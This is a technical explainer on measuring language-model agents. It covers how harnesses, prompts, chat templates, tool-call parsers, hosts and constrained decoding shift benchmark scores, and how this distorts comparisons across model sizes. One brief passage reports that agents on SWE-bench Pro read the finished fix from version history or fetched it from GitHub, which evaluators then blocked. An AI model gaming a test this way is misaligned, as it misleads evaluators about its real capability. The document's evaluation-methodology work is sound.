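# Comparing language models of different sizes on agent benchmarks: tool interfaces, prompts and reporting

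## What does an agent benchmark score measure besides the model?

A language model takes in text and produces text. To get it to fix a bug or change an airline booking, a developer adds software that offers it tools, such as a search function or a terminal, runs the tool calls it writes, and feeds the results back. This software is called the harness (many sources say "scaffold"), and the model and harness together make an agent. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of multi-step tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The main score is usually pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. However, people tend to quote the score as a fact about the model.

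A frequently cited pair of scores shows that a benchmark result depends on the harness as well as the model, though less clearly than the people who cite it assume. SWE-bench Pro is a set of software-engineering tasks from the data company Scale AI. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, at 45.89%, plus or minus 3.6 points, in Scale's standard harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a score of 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness.

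The 45.89% figure has a primary source, but the 55.4% figure is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues took it from Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. Quesma (2026) listed the same figure in April as self-reported, without citing a run. Morph now gives 55.4% as its in-house baseline for a different model, Opus 4.6, so the figure may have been attributed to the wrong model.

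Other runs of Opus 4.5 on the same 731 public tasks are better documented. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports 49.75% in Claude Code, 50.21% in Cursor and 51.80% in Auggie, which is made by Joobandi's employer. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 51.4% in Terminus-2, a plain harness that offers only a terminal. So the spread that can be traced is about six points rather than nine and a half, and Scale's margin of error could account for a good part of it.

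Newer models have since exceeded all of these scores. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale's leaderboard at 61.5%, and Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, a figure Anthropic reported in September 2026.

### One task through the loop

Joobandi describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which the model must repair how Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, handles the password-hashing scheme BCrypt. People made decisions about this task before any model attempted it. According to Scale Labs, engineers first build a container (a sealed copy of a project with everything it needs to run). They then search the project's history for a change that makes a failing test pass, and experts rewrite the developers' loose notes into a problem statement and a list of requirements.

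The harness then builds a prompt from a system prompt (standing instructions), the task, descriptions of the available tools and, on later turns, the record so far. The harness's author wrote most of that text, but the evaluator can change it. For example, when the Chinese lab MiniMax tested its M2.5 model on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code, it replaced Claude Code's default system prompt. The evaluator also picks sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The research group Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a simple test of 198 science questions, and found that their prompts differed and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. The choice of implementation hardly mattered on such a simple test. One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within noise. Epoch AI warns that prompts can matter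 much more in agentic tests.

The prompt then goes to whichever company hosts the model. Open models, whose weights anyone may download, have many hosts, and these are not equivalent. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty or truncated replies, and one that never received the requested reasoning effort, so the low, medium and high settings performed alike. The format of the request also affects scores. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the standard one.

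The model replies with text. In the Ansible task, an early reply might contain a call to a search tool with the argument "bcrypt". A parser in the harness classifies the text as a final answer, a tool call or something malformed. If it doesn't recognise a tool call, the harness never runs it.

If the parser recognises the call, the harness runs it in the container and returns the result. What the model can find depends on its tools. According to Joobandi, most agents stopped at the high-level Ansible functions that ordinary text search found, but the fix belonged in a low-level utility that one of the tests called directly. Auggie found that utility through an index of the whole codebase organised by meaning. This is a vendor's explanation of its own success on one task, but the mechanism is plausible.

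Some harnesses also use a second model. Claude Code hands certain actions to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which may affect Claude Code's ranking, according to SWE-rebench, another coding leaderboard. A score for "Opus 4.5 in Claude Code" therefore partly measures Haiku 4.5 too.

An agent with a terminal can also reach things the benchmark's builders never meant to offer. CAIS found agents reading the finished fix in the project's version history or fetching it from GitHub, so it hid the history and blocked the GitHub addresses. If an evaluator leaves those routes open, the score partly measures how readily a model looks for an existing fix.

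As the loop repeats, the record of past calls grows until the harness has to shorten it. How the harness shortens it can determine whether the model succeeds at a long task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises in a harness that condensed earlier material while keeping what the task needed.

A run ends when the model submits its work or hits a limit, and the limits vary between evaluators and sometimes between models. Scale Labs gave some models 50 turns and a capped budget, and gave others 250 turns with no cap on spending. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, MiniMax allowed two hours and reran any task whose final response was empty.

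Finally, the grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests, those that failed before the fix and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. The grader's settings can also affect the score. According to a bug report that Morph describes, one way of running Scale's public grading code timed out on any test suite that took longer than 60 seconds and marked the task unsolved, with no visible error.

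The model's developer made these choices only if it ran the benchmark itself, in which case it made nearly all of them except the choice of tasks.

### The score as a function

Zhang and colleagues write a score as B(M, H): the result on benchmark B of model M in harness H. The notation is modest, but it shows what goes wrong when someone compares two published scores that come from different harnesses. The difference splits into two parts:

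B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂) = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)]

The left-hand bracket compares the two models in the same harness, which is the comparison the reader wants. The right-hand bracket is a harness effect, the change in M₂'s score when only the harness changes. Both brackets contain B(M₂, H₁), so unless someone has run M₂ in H₁, the reader can't tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

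On Scale's own leaderboard, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scores 59.1% and Opus 4.5 scores 45.89%, a lead of 13 points. But Scale ran GPT-5.4 in a newer harness, mini-swe-agent, and lists no run of Opus 4.5 in it. When CAIS ran both models in Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%. The harness may not explain all of the change, since CAIS also closed off the version history and set its own time limits. B(M, H) is well defined only if the host, container, budget and grader are also fixed.

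Evaluation code can change a model's score even on a benchmark that doesn't involve agents. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, with no tools and no loop. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a case in which Meta's LLaMA-65B, with identical weights, scored 63.7 on MMLU under one evaluation code and 48.8 under another. The 14.9-point gap came from differences in how the two codes phrased the prompt and extracted the answer. An agent run goes through these same two steps on every turn.

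### What "size" means

M has to be specified as carefully as H when comparing small models with large ones. Size normally means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an active parameter count, because it routes each token (a word or piece of one) through only a few of its many sub-networks. Morph gives DeepSeek V4 Pro as 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion for every token, so DeepSeek's model has about four times as many parameters in total but uses about an eighth as many per token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count roughly determines the computation per token. An author who calls a model "small" has to say which count the word refers to.

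An agent benchmark score can also depend on quantization, which means storing the model's weights at lower precision so that they take up less memory. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 27 at 8 bits. Quantization rounds the weights but doesn't change the parameter count. Whoever hosts the model often chooses the precision, and a results table may list the model under the same name regardless.

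Parameter count is also a poor guide to performance across model families and generations. On Scale's leaderboard, Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, scores 38.7% and Llama 3.1 405B scores 11.2%, though the two may not have had the same turn limit. A cleaner test of size compares models in a size ladder, a set from one family that differ mainly in parameter count.

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so people fall back on price or product tier, which are weak proxies for size. MiniMax sells M2.5 at two speeds with identical capability and charges twice as much for the faster one. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 and $25 for Opus 4.5, according to Morph's price list. That cut could reflect a smaller model, cheaper hardware or stiffer competition, and outsiders cannot tell which. A higher tier also doesn't guarantee a higher score.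 On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 70.6% for the mid-tier Sonnet 5.5 and 66.4% for Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much.

### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence on harnesses and model size.

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and tests decide whether a patch works. It is close to its ceiling: Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had a top score of 97.0% on 1 September 2026. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company says that scores increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks during training.
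- SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public. In September 2026 Scale released a revised public set of 642, so older and newer scores are different measurements.
- Terminal-Bench sets jobs at a command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, checks whether a model writes the right function call with the right arguments. It began with single calls and later added longer exchanges.
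- tau-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of that model can noticeably move the score.
- GAIA asks questions that take several steps of searching, reading and calculation, each with one short answer that a program can check.

### Three readings of one number

Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress, or a property of a deployed agent. They hold that, given how scores are now reported, only the last reading is well defined. That seems right, though they accept that a score can support a comparison of models if every model ran in the same named harness, in which case the ranking holds only for that harness.

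Rising scores are a risky measure of model progress because harnesses and limits change while the benchmark's name stays the same. When Scale launched SWE-bench Pro in 2025, GPT-5 had the top score, at 23.3%. The top score is now 61.5%, a rise of 38 points. But GPT-5's own score on the same board has risen to 41.8%, which accounts for almost half of that increase. Scale Labs does not explain why GPT-5's score rose. The current entry is labeled "High", so a higher reasoning setting may have contributed, and so may a looser turn limit. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its harness had a major upgrade in February 2026, so a trend line across that date reflects both better models and a better harness.

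A score that mixes the effects of the model and its harness is no problem for someone choosing a product. A team deciding in February 2026 whether to use Claude Code with Opus 4.5 needed the score of that exact pair, tested as sold. MiniMax's runs in Claude Code replaced the system prompt, so they measure a combination that few customers would use. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding harness, because its users are likely to rely on that interface.

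## How does a model's text become a tool call, and where can calls be lost?

A chain of programs turns parts of a model's text into the tool calls reported in a results table, and each program can lose some calls. A lost call often produces no error message, so in the log it looks as though the model never wrote the call.

### The chain

Before the model writes anything, the harness sends a list of messages and a list of tool descriptions to a server, the program that runs the model. (vLLM and SGLang are two open-source servers.) The server applies the model's chat template, a rule that turns both lists into the single text given to the model. Anything the template leaves out never reaches the model. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, found that the template of DeepSeek-Coder, an open coding model, never inserts the tool descriptions.

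The model then writes its reply. A tool call has a payload, which names the tool and its arguments, and an envelope, the markers that separate the call from ordinary prose. Different models learn different envelopes in training. The parser searches the reply for one kind of envelope, reads the payload and moves the call into a separate list. The harness runs only the calls in that list, and the template adds their results to the text for the next turn.

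Here is an invented example of how this goes wrong. A shop's harness offers a tool named get_order, and a customer asks where order 1042 is. The model writes this inside an ordinary code block:

```
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1042"}}
```

The JSON has the right tool and argument, but it lacks the pair of tool-call tags that this parser requires around a call. The server therefore returns an empty list of tool calls, leaves the JSON in the ordinary text field, and reports status 200 (success). The harness finds no call, treats the JSON as the model's final answer, and ends the run. The grader marks the task as failed.

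A silent call is one that the model wrote but the parser didn't recognise, so it never ran. Wang and Sang define it with two functions of the model's text Y. C(Y) is 1 if the text contains an intended call, and P(Y) is the list of calls the parser returns. A call is silent when C(Y) = 1 and P(Y) is empty. Benchmarks normally record P(Y) or what follows from it, not Y itself.

Calls can also disappear earlier in the chain. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, on vLLM. Moonshot's own service had returned 1,286 valid calls on a set of 4,000 test requests. The vLLM set-up returned 218, and the developer traced the shortfall to three faults:

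- vLLM dropped a setting that makes the template end with a marker opening the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model carried on the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the code for that list into the prompt.
- The parser required a full stop in each call's ID. When the model wrote a shorter ID, the parser hit an error and discarded a valid call.

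Only the third fault produced silent calls. The first two damaged the prompt, so the model wrote fewer good calls, and no parser could have recovered the missing ones. The post's table shows 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts after the fixes, though its text gives 971.

According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), open-source parsers could return invalid calls when the server streamed more than one token at a time.

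### One model, scored at 0% and at 96%

Wang and Sang's main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters. For the Qwen2.5 family, vLLM's documentation recommends the Hermes parser, which accepts only calls wrapped in tool-call tags. The Coder models tend to write bare JSON instead. A vLLM user reported this mismatch in January 2026, and *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system for engineering simulations, reports the same behavior.

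Wang and Sang compared the documented set-up with an adapter that a user had written for this model, consisting of a template and a matching parser. They kept the weights, tasks, sampling settings and scorer the same. With the adapter, the score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 on simple_python, the part of BFCL that asks for single function calls, and from 0.00 to 0.19 on multi_turn_base, which has longer exchanges. With the documented set-up, there were no request errors, and 166 of the model's 200 first replies contained a JSON call to an available tool.

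They then swapped the template and the parser separately and counted how many of the 200 first replies yielded a call:

| | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

The dedicated parser looks for a different pair of tags than the Hermes parser does, and the examples in the dedicated template get the model to write them. With the old template, the model writes no tags, so neither parser finds a call. With the dedicated template, it writes tags that the Hermes parser doesn't accept. An evaluator who changed only the parser or only the template would get zero either way, and could easily conclude that the model can't call tools.

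The new template changes what the model writes, so the rise to 0.96 doesn't show exactly how much the old parser lost. Wang and Sang therefore ran a simple JSON extractor, without access to the answers, on the 100 original simple_python replies. It recovered 97 calls, and 92 of them passed BFCL's official checker. The benchmark had given these replies a score of zero, although at least 92 of the 100 were correct. This is the study's strongest result because it uses the model's original text.

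Wang and Sang replayed the rules of vLLM's parser over 4,254 stored replies and found no call that it should have accepted but didn't, so the parser may not have been at fault. A more lenient parser isn't always safe either, because it may treat JSON given as an illustration as a call to run.

### How silent calls distort a trend with size

Wang and Sang also tested two series of models of increasing size with the documented Hermes set-up. Each model got 100 programming problems and one tool, run_tests, which tests a piece of code. They counted the replies from which the server extracted a call, and used a text-matching rule to count how many of the rest looked like calls.

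| Parameters | Coder: parsed | Coder: call-shaped, unparsed | Instruct: parsed | Instruct: call-shaped, unparsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 56 |
| 7B | 0 | 21 | 63 | 21 |
| 14B | 0 | 36 | 77 | 19 |
| 32B | 0 | 80 | 88 | 8 |

Qwen2.5-Instruct is the general-purpose counterpart of Qwen2.5-Coder. A third set of models of different sizes came from Qwen3, a later family that wraps its tool calls in the Hermes format. The server parsed 86 calls from the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 44 at 1.7 billion, 70 at 4 billion and 97 at 8 billion. It failed to parse only four replies that looked like tool calls, one each at 0.6 and 1.7 billion and two at 4 billion.

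A little arithmetic explains why this matters for comparisons of size. Let e(s) be the share of attempts in which a model of size s writes a call, and a(s) the share of those calls that the parser accepts. The call frequency in the log is then

r(s) = e(s) × a(s)

A reader who wants to know how e changes with size sees only r. In the Coder ladder, a is zero throughout, so r stays at zero even though e rises steeply. In the Instruct ladder, a rises with size, so r rises faster than e. Adding the parsed and unparsed columns gives 67 call-shaped replies at 3B and 96 at 32B, an increase of less than half. But the parser accepted 16% of them at 3B and 92% at 32B, so the logged frequency rose eightfold, from 11 to 88. Comparing r across families can even reverse the order of the models. Qwen3 appears to use its tool 97 times at 8B, while Qwen2.5-Coder appears never to use it at 32B.

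Some lost calls in the Instruct ladder result from model errors rather than the interface. Of the 89 unparsed replies at 3B, 41 had invalid JSON payloads, mostly because the model put Python code inside a quoted string without escaping the code's quotation marks. Another 26 failed only because extra text followed the JSON. A stricter or looser parser would therefore change the 3B model's call frequency considerably but barely affect the 32B model's.

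How well a repair works can also depend on model size. The dedicated adapter recovered 84 calls per 100 from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but only 1 per 100 from the 3B model, which did not follow the template's examples and output plain code instead.

The exact counts in the table are uncertain. In a sample that people checked, 36 of the 40 replies flagged by the rule were calls. At that rate, the 80 at 32B would fall to about 72. Wang and Sang also stored only the first 4,000 characters of each reply, and 18 of the 100 replies at 32B reached that limit, so the rule may have missed some calls. A repeat with 300 randomly chosen problems gave 0, 4, 30, 40 and 81 per 100, which supports the rise but changes the 7B figure by nine. The steady rise in silent calls was observed in one model family, on one programming task, with one mismatched parser. The Qwen3 ladder changes both the model family and the match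 with the parser, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

### More calls, but not many more solved tasks

On the 115 retail tasks of tau-bench, restoring the calls with the adapter raised the number executed from 0 to 636, and calls reached a tool in 103 tasks, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10. If the two set-ups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). A small Llama model played the customer, so the scores aren't comparable with published ones.

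A model can score above zero even when its tools don't work. The broken set-up solved its 7 tasks without making any tool calls, presumably because the correct outcome was to leave the shop's records unchanged.

The programming problems gave a similar result. With the adapter, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62 of 100 problems, up from 53, and 178 of the random set of 300, up from 160. Neither gain is significant after Wang and Sang's correction for 27 comparisons. They also trained two copies of the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and changed only the parser. There were 10 tool executions during one copy's training and 16,844 during the other's, but the copies solved similar numbers of 542 held-out problems, 430 and 427. Each parser was tested in only one short training run.

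When a log contains no tool calls, strengthening the instructions may not help. On the 1.5B Coder model, an instruction that made the tool compulsory left parsed calls at zero and cut solved problems from 31 to 15.

### Constraining what the model can write

A server can use constrained decoding to prevent badly formed calls instead of trying to parse them. It determines which tokens a grammar or schema permits next and sets the probability of all others to zero. A strict tool schema applies this method to tool calls.

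Wang and Sang found that a strict schema helped Llama-3.1-8B substantially. The parser could read this model's calls, but 22 in 100 named the wrong tool. For example, when asked to write a function that checks passwords, the model tried to call that function as a tool instead of sending its code to run_tests. The schema reduced the wrong calls to zero and raised solved problems from 44 to 61 out of 100 (p < 0.0001). But the 44 came from a set-up with the official template. A plainer set-up had already solved 49, and the 12-point gain over that one isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A fuller description of the tool barely helped, and asking the model to reason first raised wrong calls to 59 in 100.

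There is a simple argument that constraints can't hurt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider the probability P(Y\*) that a model writes the correct answer Y\*. Let Zₜ be the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens at step t on the way to that answer. Blocking the other tokens scales up the permitted ones, so the new probability is

P_C(Y\*) = P(Y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

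No Zₜ exceeds 1, so the probability can't fall as long as the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on reasoning problems, with models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, are consistent with this. They didn't test tool calls, where these conditions fail more easily.

A model may be unable to call tools if the harness also requires its final answer to follow a JSON schema. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) traced this failure through SGLang in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*. At every step, the schema's grammar forbids the angle bracket that opens a Qwen tool-call tag, so the model cannot write a call and there are no silent calls to find. Lee (2026) reports in *Repair, Not Improvement* that every open model in that study went from always calling tools to never calling them. Li, Zhang and Lv's remedy is to let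 the model use its tools first and apply the schema afterwards.

A constraint can also make a model worse at declining to call a tool. Lee gave Qwen3 models a list of ten tools and restricted their answers to a tool name or "None". In English, correct refusals fell by 29.5 points at 0.6B, 26.5 at 1.7B and 8.8 at 4B, while correct tool choices rose by 17.0, 11.2 and 59.6. The Korean results showed no such pattern with size. Nguyen and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out this loss, because it assumes that only one exact string is correct, while a model can decline in many wordings and the grammar permits only one of them.

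Lee also tested a third condition, which had no grammar and only stopped the model at the end of its first line. This accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points that the 4B model gained in choosing tools, so without this condition an evaluator could easily have credited the grammar with most of the gain.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the most puzzling result. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for JSON, all the output was valid and 91.5% of the entries were correct. When a schema enforced the same format, all the output was still valid but only 48.0% of the entries were correct. Almost every error was a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the schema's grammar had allowed every answer the model gave without it, blocking other tokens should have changed very little. Perhaps the grammar excluded something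 harmless that the validator accepts, such as a different order of fields, or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

Constrained decoding can hurt large models too. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a test of structured output without tools, found that constraints raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but cut that of the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 from 92.5% to 35.0%. Switching on constrained decoding for every model can therefore favor some models over others, and an evaluator who does it should test each model with and without it.

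### The same weights from different hosts

Many evaluators never see the template or the parser, because they rent the model from a host. Moonshot AI has published the most detailed checks of how hosts differ in tool calling. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and computes two figures. Schema accuracy is the share of attempted calls whose tool and arguments fit the declared schema. Trigger similarity is an F1 score for how well the host agrees with Moonshot's own service about which requests should lead to a call. It combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Because sampling is random, Moonshot's service agrees with itself only about 84% of the time on the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, so Moonshot accepts any trigger similarity above 80%.

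In November 2025, schema accuracy for that version ranged from 72% at Together to 100% at several hosts. Six of the sixteen entries lay between 72% and 76%, which suggests a shared cause. One of the six was vLLM, whose remaining errors included calls to tools that had appeared earlier in a conversation but were no longer available. According to vLLM's post, Moonshot's service blocks such calls with constrained decoding, so Moonshot measures other hosts against the model plus a constraint.

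Neither figure is enough alone. Every call from Groq was valid, but its trigger similarity was only 69.5%. Nebius attempted 644 calls, about half as many as Moonshot's 1,274. A host's score with one model is also a poor guide to its score with another. DeepInfra scored 100% on this version and 87% on Kimi K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud scored 72% and 96%.

Moonshot competes with these hosts, and they may have fixed their faults since. But it has published its test code and half of the requests, so others can repeat the check. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot AI released with the later Kimi K2.6, still describes differences between hosts as widespread and attributes many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings.

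Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found hosts that reported success and sent back an empty reply when a request had failed. A harness can't distinguish such a reply from an empty output from the model. They work for a company that routes requests between hosts, and they don't say how often these errors occurred. Epoch AI found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Server software can also affect scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a survey in which one model's score on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 points across five servers.

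Size comparisons are especially vulnerable to this because an evaluator may run the small model on a local machine and use a hosted service for the large one. The two models then differ in template, parser and constraints as well as size.

### A conformance test

A short test before the benchmark can catch most of these faults. Wang and Sang published a 98-line script that covers the second step below and a basic version of the third. The other steps are based on the failures described above. The evaluator runs the whole test separately for each model, size and host.

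1. Record the versions of the model, template, parser and server, along with the sampling settings. A publisher can change a template without changing the weights.
2. Force a call, as a positive control. Many servers have a setting that requires the model to use a tool. Send a simple request with it switched on, and check that the right name and readable arguments come back.
3. Repeat without forcing, since the server may handle forced calls differently. Include tasks that need a tool, tasks where no tool fits, and conversations that already contain tool calls, which is where two of Kimi K2's three faults appeared. Use the same streaming mode and answer schema as the benchmark.
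4. Keep the complete text of every reply as it was before parsing. A server may remove a call from the text once it has parsed it, so the raw output has to come from an earlier point.
5. Count the silent calls for each model under a written rule, and read a sample by hand to see how often the rule is wrong.

The combination of results narrows down the cause:

| Forced call | Unforced calls | Call-shaped text in raw replies | Likely cause |
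|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | None | Yes | The parser doesn't match the model's format |
| Works | None | Yes | Silent calls in normal operation |
| Works | None | No | The model declined, the template or prompt is faulty, or a constraint blocks calls |
| Works | Some | Yes | Partial loss, which may differ by size |

For the last case, the useful figure is the silent share, which is silent calls divided by silent plus parsed calls. In Wang and Sang's data, it is 84% for Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B, 8% for Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B, and 3% for Qwen3 4B. A small test can't prove that the share is zero. If a model writes 100 calls and none is silent, the true share could still be about 3%.

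When the shares differ between models, the evaluator should look for a matching template and parser and rerun the test. If no working pair exists for a model, the evaluator should report its tool use as untested rather than as zero.

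## Does the form of the tool interface favour some models?

Even when the parser recognises every call, the form of the interface can favour some models. One model may write reliable JSON calls but broken scripts, while another does better with scripts. Evaluators often try to remove this advantage by giving every model "the same interface", but that phrase has two meanings.

### Two kinds of shared interface

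Giving every model the same interface can mean that they all read the same tool descriptions and have to write their calls in the same format. This keeps the instructions constant, but some models may be more familiar with the format than others, and a model that was trained on a similar one has an advantage.

In the second meaning, every model has the same tools and permissions, but the server describes the tools through each model's own chat template, and the model writes calls in the format it was trained on. No model has to learn an unfamiliar format from the prompt. However, the models receive different text, and one may have a better template than another.

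In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to call tools, and tested them with both kinds of interface. They gave every model an identical system prompt for tests drawn from the three training datasets, and used each model's native template for BFCL and API-Bank, another tool-calling benchmark. They report scores only for the shared prompt, so readers can't check whether the trend with size is the same for both interfaces.

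The shared prompt is reasonably fair in this study because all six models come from one family. It requires JSON inside tool-call tags, which is the format Qwen3 uses. If an evaluator added a Llama model and gave it the same prompt, the prompt would favour Qwen3.

Training on similar examples can also change the apparent effect of model size. Before the extra training, the 0.6B model reproduced the reference calls on 66.0% of one test set and the 32B model on 78.3%. After both had trained on examples from the same dataset, in the same format, they scored 85.6% and 88.7%, which narrowed the gap from 12.3 points to 3.1. The models also learned other patterns in the dataset, so the narrowing can't be attributed to the format alone.

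### One task in four forms

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent which of orders 1042, 1043 and 1044 cost the most. With native JSON calls, the model writes three calls to a tool named get_order:

```
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1042"}}
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1043"}}
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1044"}}
```

The harness adds three complete order records to the model's text, and the model compares the prices itself.

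With text calls, the harness describes the tool in the ordinary prompt and asks for a simple format, such as one line per call:

```
CALL get_order 1042
CALL get_order 1043
CALL get_order 1044
```

A model can use this format even if it never trained on tool calls, provided it follows instructions well. The harness developer has to design the format and write a parser for it.

With a shell, the model has a command line and works out the rest:

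```
for id in 1042 1043 1044; do
  curl -s "$SHOP_URL/orders/$id" | jq -r '[.id, .total] | @tsv'
done | sort -k2 -n | tail -1
```

This command fetches the orders, sorts them by price and returns only the most expensive one, so the model receives one line instead of three records. But the model has to be able to call the shop's service from the shell, and it can do anything else the shell's permissions allow.

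With code calls, the harness offers the tools as functions and runs a script that the model writes:

```
orders = [get_order(order_id=n) for n in ("1042", "1043", "1044")]
print(max(orders, key=lambda order: order["total"])["order_id"])
```

The script also returns only the answer, and a restricted runtime can limit it to the listed functions. However, the model has to write order["total"] before it has seen an order, so the script fails if the shop stores the price under another name. With JSON calls, the model would have read the records first.

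### Text calls compared with native calls

Some models do better without the tool-call format they were trained on. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on version 3 of BFCL. They ran each model that supported native calls in both native mode and prompt mode, which uses text calls, and reported the better result. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B did better in prompt mode on every part of the benchmark.

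They report only the winning scores for these two models, 54.2% and 45.3% overall, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Its cause is also unclear, because the native parser failed on Gemma's output in the same evaluation and parsing faults may have lowered Llama's native scores too.

They print both sets of scores for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model:

| Part of BFCL | Native mode | Prompt mode |
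|---|---|---|
| Single-turn tasks written by experts | 65.4% | 76.7% |
| Single-turn tasks contributed by users | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Multi-turn tasks | 37.0% | 0.8% |
| Declining to call an unsuitable tool | 88.5% | 45.4% |
| Overall | 64.4% | 46.6% |

Sassella and colleagues write that prompt mode is clearly better on both groups of single-turn tasks, but their table shows native mode slightly ahead on the second. They suggest that GPT-5 nano did some simple arithmetic itself instead of calling the tool, which BFCL marks as wrong even when the answer is right. The scores for declining to call a tool fit this explanation. Prompt mode seems to have made the model more likely to call tools, which raises its score when a task requires a call and lowers it otherwise.

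The overall score also gives a lot of weight to not calling tools. Minerva-7B, an Italian model, scored zero on all three groups that require calls and 99.9% on declining to call a tool, for an overall score of 25.0%. A model can therefore score about 25% even if the interface prevents it from calling tools at all.

The largest reported gain from text calls is in *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025), where average accuracy rose from 69.1% with native calls to 87.5% with text calls. The study used 32 customer messages written for two simulated assistants, one at a music venue and one for mental health support. Johnson and colleagues tested ten models with two versions of each prompt and five repeats, for 6,400 trials. In the text condition, the model reasoned briefly and then listed every tool with YES or NO beside it.

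The change of format may explain only part of that gain. The text prompt also told the model to think first, made it decide whether to use each tool, and left the reply to the customer for a separate step. Any of these could help even a model that writes JSON well. The tools took no arguments, so the study doesn't show whether text works as well when a call must include an order number or a date.

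Open models gained 26.1 points on average and closed models 10.6. Johnson and colleagues suggest that closed-model developers invest more in training for structured calls. But two of the five open models account for much of the difference: Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%. The other three gained about 16 points on average. The open models also all ran on Together AI, while the closed models ran on their developers' own services. In Moonshot AI's November 2025 check, Together had one of the lowest scores for valid Kimi K2 calls, so some of Kimi's 50-point gain may come from avoiding a fault at Together.

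### Code calls

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with Python scripts on 309 BFCL tasks, using 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models averaged 78.6% with JSON and 77.0% with code. But three OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, while the average for the other eleven rose from 78.0% to 82.3%.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini failed for the same reason. The harness required each script to be an argument in a tool call, so the script was inside a JSON string, where a line break is written as a backslash followed by the letter n. Their scripts still contained those two characters where Python needed a real line break, probably because the models had escaped it twice. Python rejected any script longer than one line. The prompt included a warning against this, but a small repair step in the harness might have recovered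 many of the scripts. The drop is therefore little evidence of whether these models can program.

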